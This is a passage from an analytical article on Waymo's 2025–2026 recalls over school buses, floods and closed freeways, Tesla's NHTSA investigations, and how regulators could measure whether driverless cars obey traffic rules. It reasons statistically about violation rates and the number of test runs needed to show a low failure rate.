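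In this case the car initially obeyed the rule, and then a person gave it a wrong input. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account does not cover why the car needed help or whether its own software had detected the signals.

Any rule that accepts answers from remote assistants depends on those answers being right. If a car asks for help at one bus in ten, and assistants answer wrongly once in 500 requests, it will pass one bus in 5,000 illegally even with perfect software. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey (2026) wrote that companies' policies and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely, and urged the agency to investigate them.

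### The position in November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the update failed, but it will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

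Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. If NHTSA counted all 19 early violations in Austin, at least 20 more must have come after the update. But the agency's public summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, so it may have counted differently.

Violations could have become less frequent after the update even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. For example, if there were 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the roughly 35 school weeks that followed, 60% came after the update, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.9. The update could have removed the fault that Waymo described while other causes remained.

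Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In January, Waymo said that its cars safely handled "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, and schools were open for 25 weeks between March and November, the cars would have met about 75,000 stopped buses. If they committed no violations, the 3/*n* limit on the violation rate would be one in 25,000.

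However, not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case of the fault, on 22 September, and nobody issued a citation for it. In Austin, the violations were discovered only because the buses carried cameras and somebody reviewed the video. The limit of one in 25,000 therefore applies to citations, and the violation rate could be higher.

Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers often break the rule. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January, and Waymo's safety chief said human drivers in the district committed more than 10,000 violations a year before a recent reduction. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encounters stopped school buses. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of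 its vehicles had encountered one.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded roads and closed freeways raise similar questions about where a failure began. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) confirms that the car in San Antonio detected the flood water before driving into it.

Waymo left the report's space for the cause blank. The Next Web attributes the failure to a decision system with no condition that required a full stop for water. That would fit the events, but the car might also have had such a condition and judged the water too shallow to trigger it.

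Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. As an interim measure, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This depends on Waymo predicting where floods will occur. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the storm had flooded streets before forecasters issued a flash-flood advisory. It said official alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Waymo had already suspended service in San Antonio, and it then halted service in Atlanta and three other Texas cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

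The closed-freeway case began in Phoenix, where six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on two days in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It does not specify whether prioritisation, perception or both failed in any particular car.

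| Recall | What the cars did | What Waymo blames | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | stopped or slowed, then drove on | the order of two rules, after a change in predictions | new order, with other changes around buses |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | detected water, slowed and drove in | no cause given | limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix still to come |
| Closed freeways, July 2026 | passed closure signs or drove between cones | wrong priorities, failed recognition or both | better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds |

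In all three cases, Waymo made a change and similar failures followed. The May freeway incidents happened in a different region and involved a different kind of closure than those in April, which is consistent with a fix that was too narrow.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's cars provide a less clear test of a system with far fewer written rules. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic-law violations by cars using the company's driver-assistance software, including running red lights and entering opposing lanes. A human driver has to supervise this software, so NHTSA learns only of violations the driver did not prevent. These may understate how often the software would break the law without supervision.

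If Tesla's current software still resembles the version 12 that Musk described, with almost no hand-written driving code, investigators may have no written priority order to examine. Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to two named rules and change their order. Without such rules, Tesla would have to find the cause in the training data, or retrain the network and test whether the fault was gone. Waymo still committed further violations, however, even though it could find the fault.

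NHTSA documented at least 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, an older Tesla system, hit emergency vehicles at crash scenes, according to FreightWaves. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and updated their software, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The two companies' systems differ in their design, the roads they drive on, and how humans are involved, so these cases can't show which design follows rules better.

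### What crash rates measure

Waymo's record looks much better in crash statistics. Streetsblog USA cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's own figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. These percentages needn't match, because they cover different kinds of crash, and the independent result supports Waymo's general claim.

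Crash statistics reveal little about compliance with a particular rule, though. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so the 12 citations it lists would not change its crash rate. If illegally passing a bus caused a collision once in 5,000 times, a fleet that did so 50 times a year would average one such collision a century, and its crash statistics would not show the risk beforehand.

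A crash also doesn't show that the car broke a rule. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its own model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed as the car. NHTSA is examining how the car should behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits, since a slower approach might have prevented the collision.

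Both kinds of evidence matter to someone deciding whether to allow driverless cars. A large reduction in injuries could outweigh a few dozen illegal passes that hurt nobody. But the reduction comes from the whole system in all its driving, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars obey the school-bus rule.

### What US regulators require

No federal standard yet requires proof that a driverless vehicle obeys traffic rules. NHTSA announced in 2026 that it was developing "National Competency Standards", which it describes as the world's first automated-vehicle performance standards to meet the objectivity requirements of US vehicle-safety law. It is also updating its safety guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. According to Newsquawk's *US NHTSA says it expects to introduce its first federal safety standards*, the agency expects to introduce its first standards for automated driving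 by January 2029.

Much of the other federal work concerns equipment. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* lists eight planned changes to existing vehicle standards to suit automated vehicles. NHTSA's revisions cover items that may make little sense in a car without a driver, such as mirrors, displays and sun visors, and do not test how the car drives.

For now, NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Its standing order on crash reporting remains in force, as AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* notes, but many violations involve no crash. NHTSA therefore had to ask Waymo separately for video of school-bus incidents the order did not cover. The Austin case suggests a regulator also needs records from someone other than the developer.

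In July 2026 NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison also wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Morrison called the failure to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that they were rare edge cases, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. He asked developers to present solutions by the end of that month. Developers have to achieve the result the letter describes, but they can choose between written rules and more training to do so.

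Responsibility for the rules is in dispute. AASHTO, the association of state transport officials, accepts that the federal government should regulate vehicle design, construction and performance, but wants states and local governments to keep primary authority over the rules of the road. A federal test of whether a car stops for school buses would involve both areas of authority, because it would measure the car's performance against state law.

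Such a test would also need a set number of runs. If a car stops for a bus on a test track ten times out of ten, its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 26%. After 300 clean runs that upper limit falls to 1%, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. A regulator could use the track to check that the car follows the basic rule and handles chosen exceptions, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant. To measure the failure rate on real streets, the regulator would need the number of buses the cars meet and an independent count of the ones they pass.
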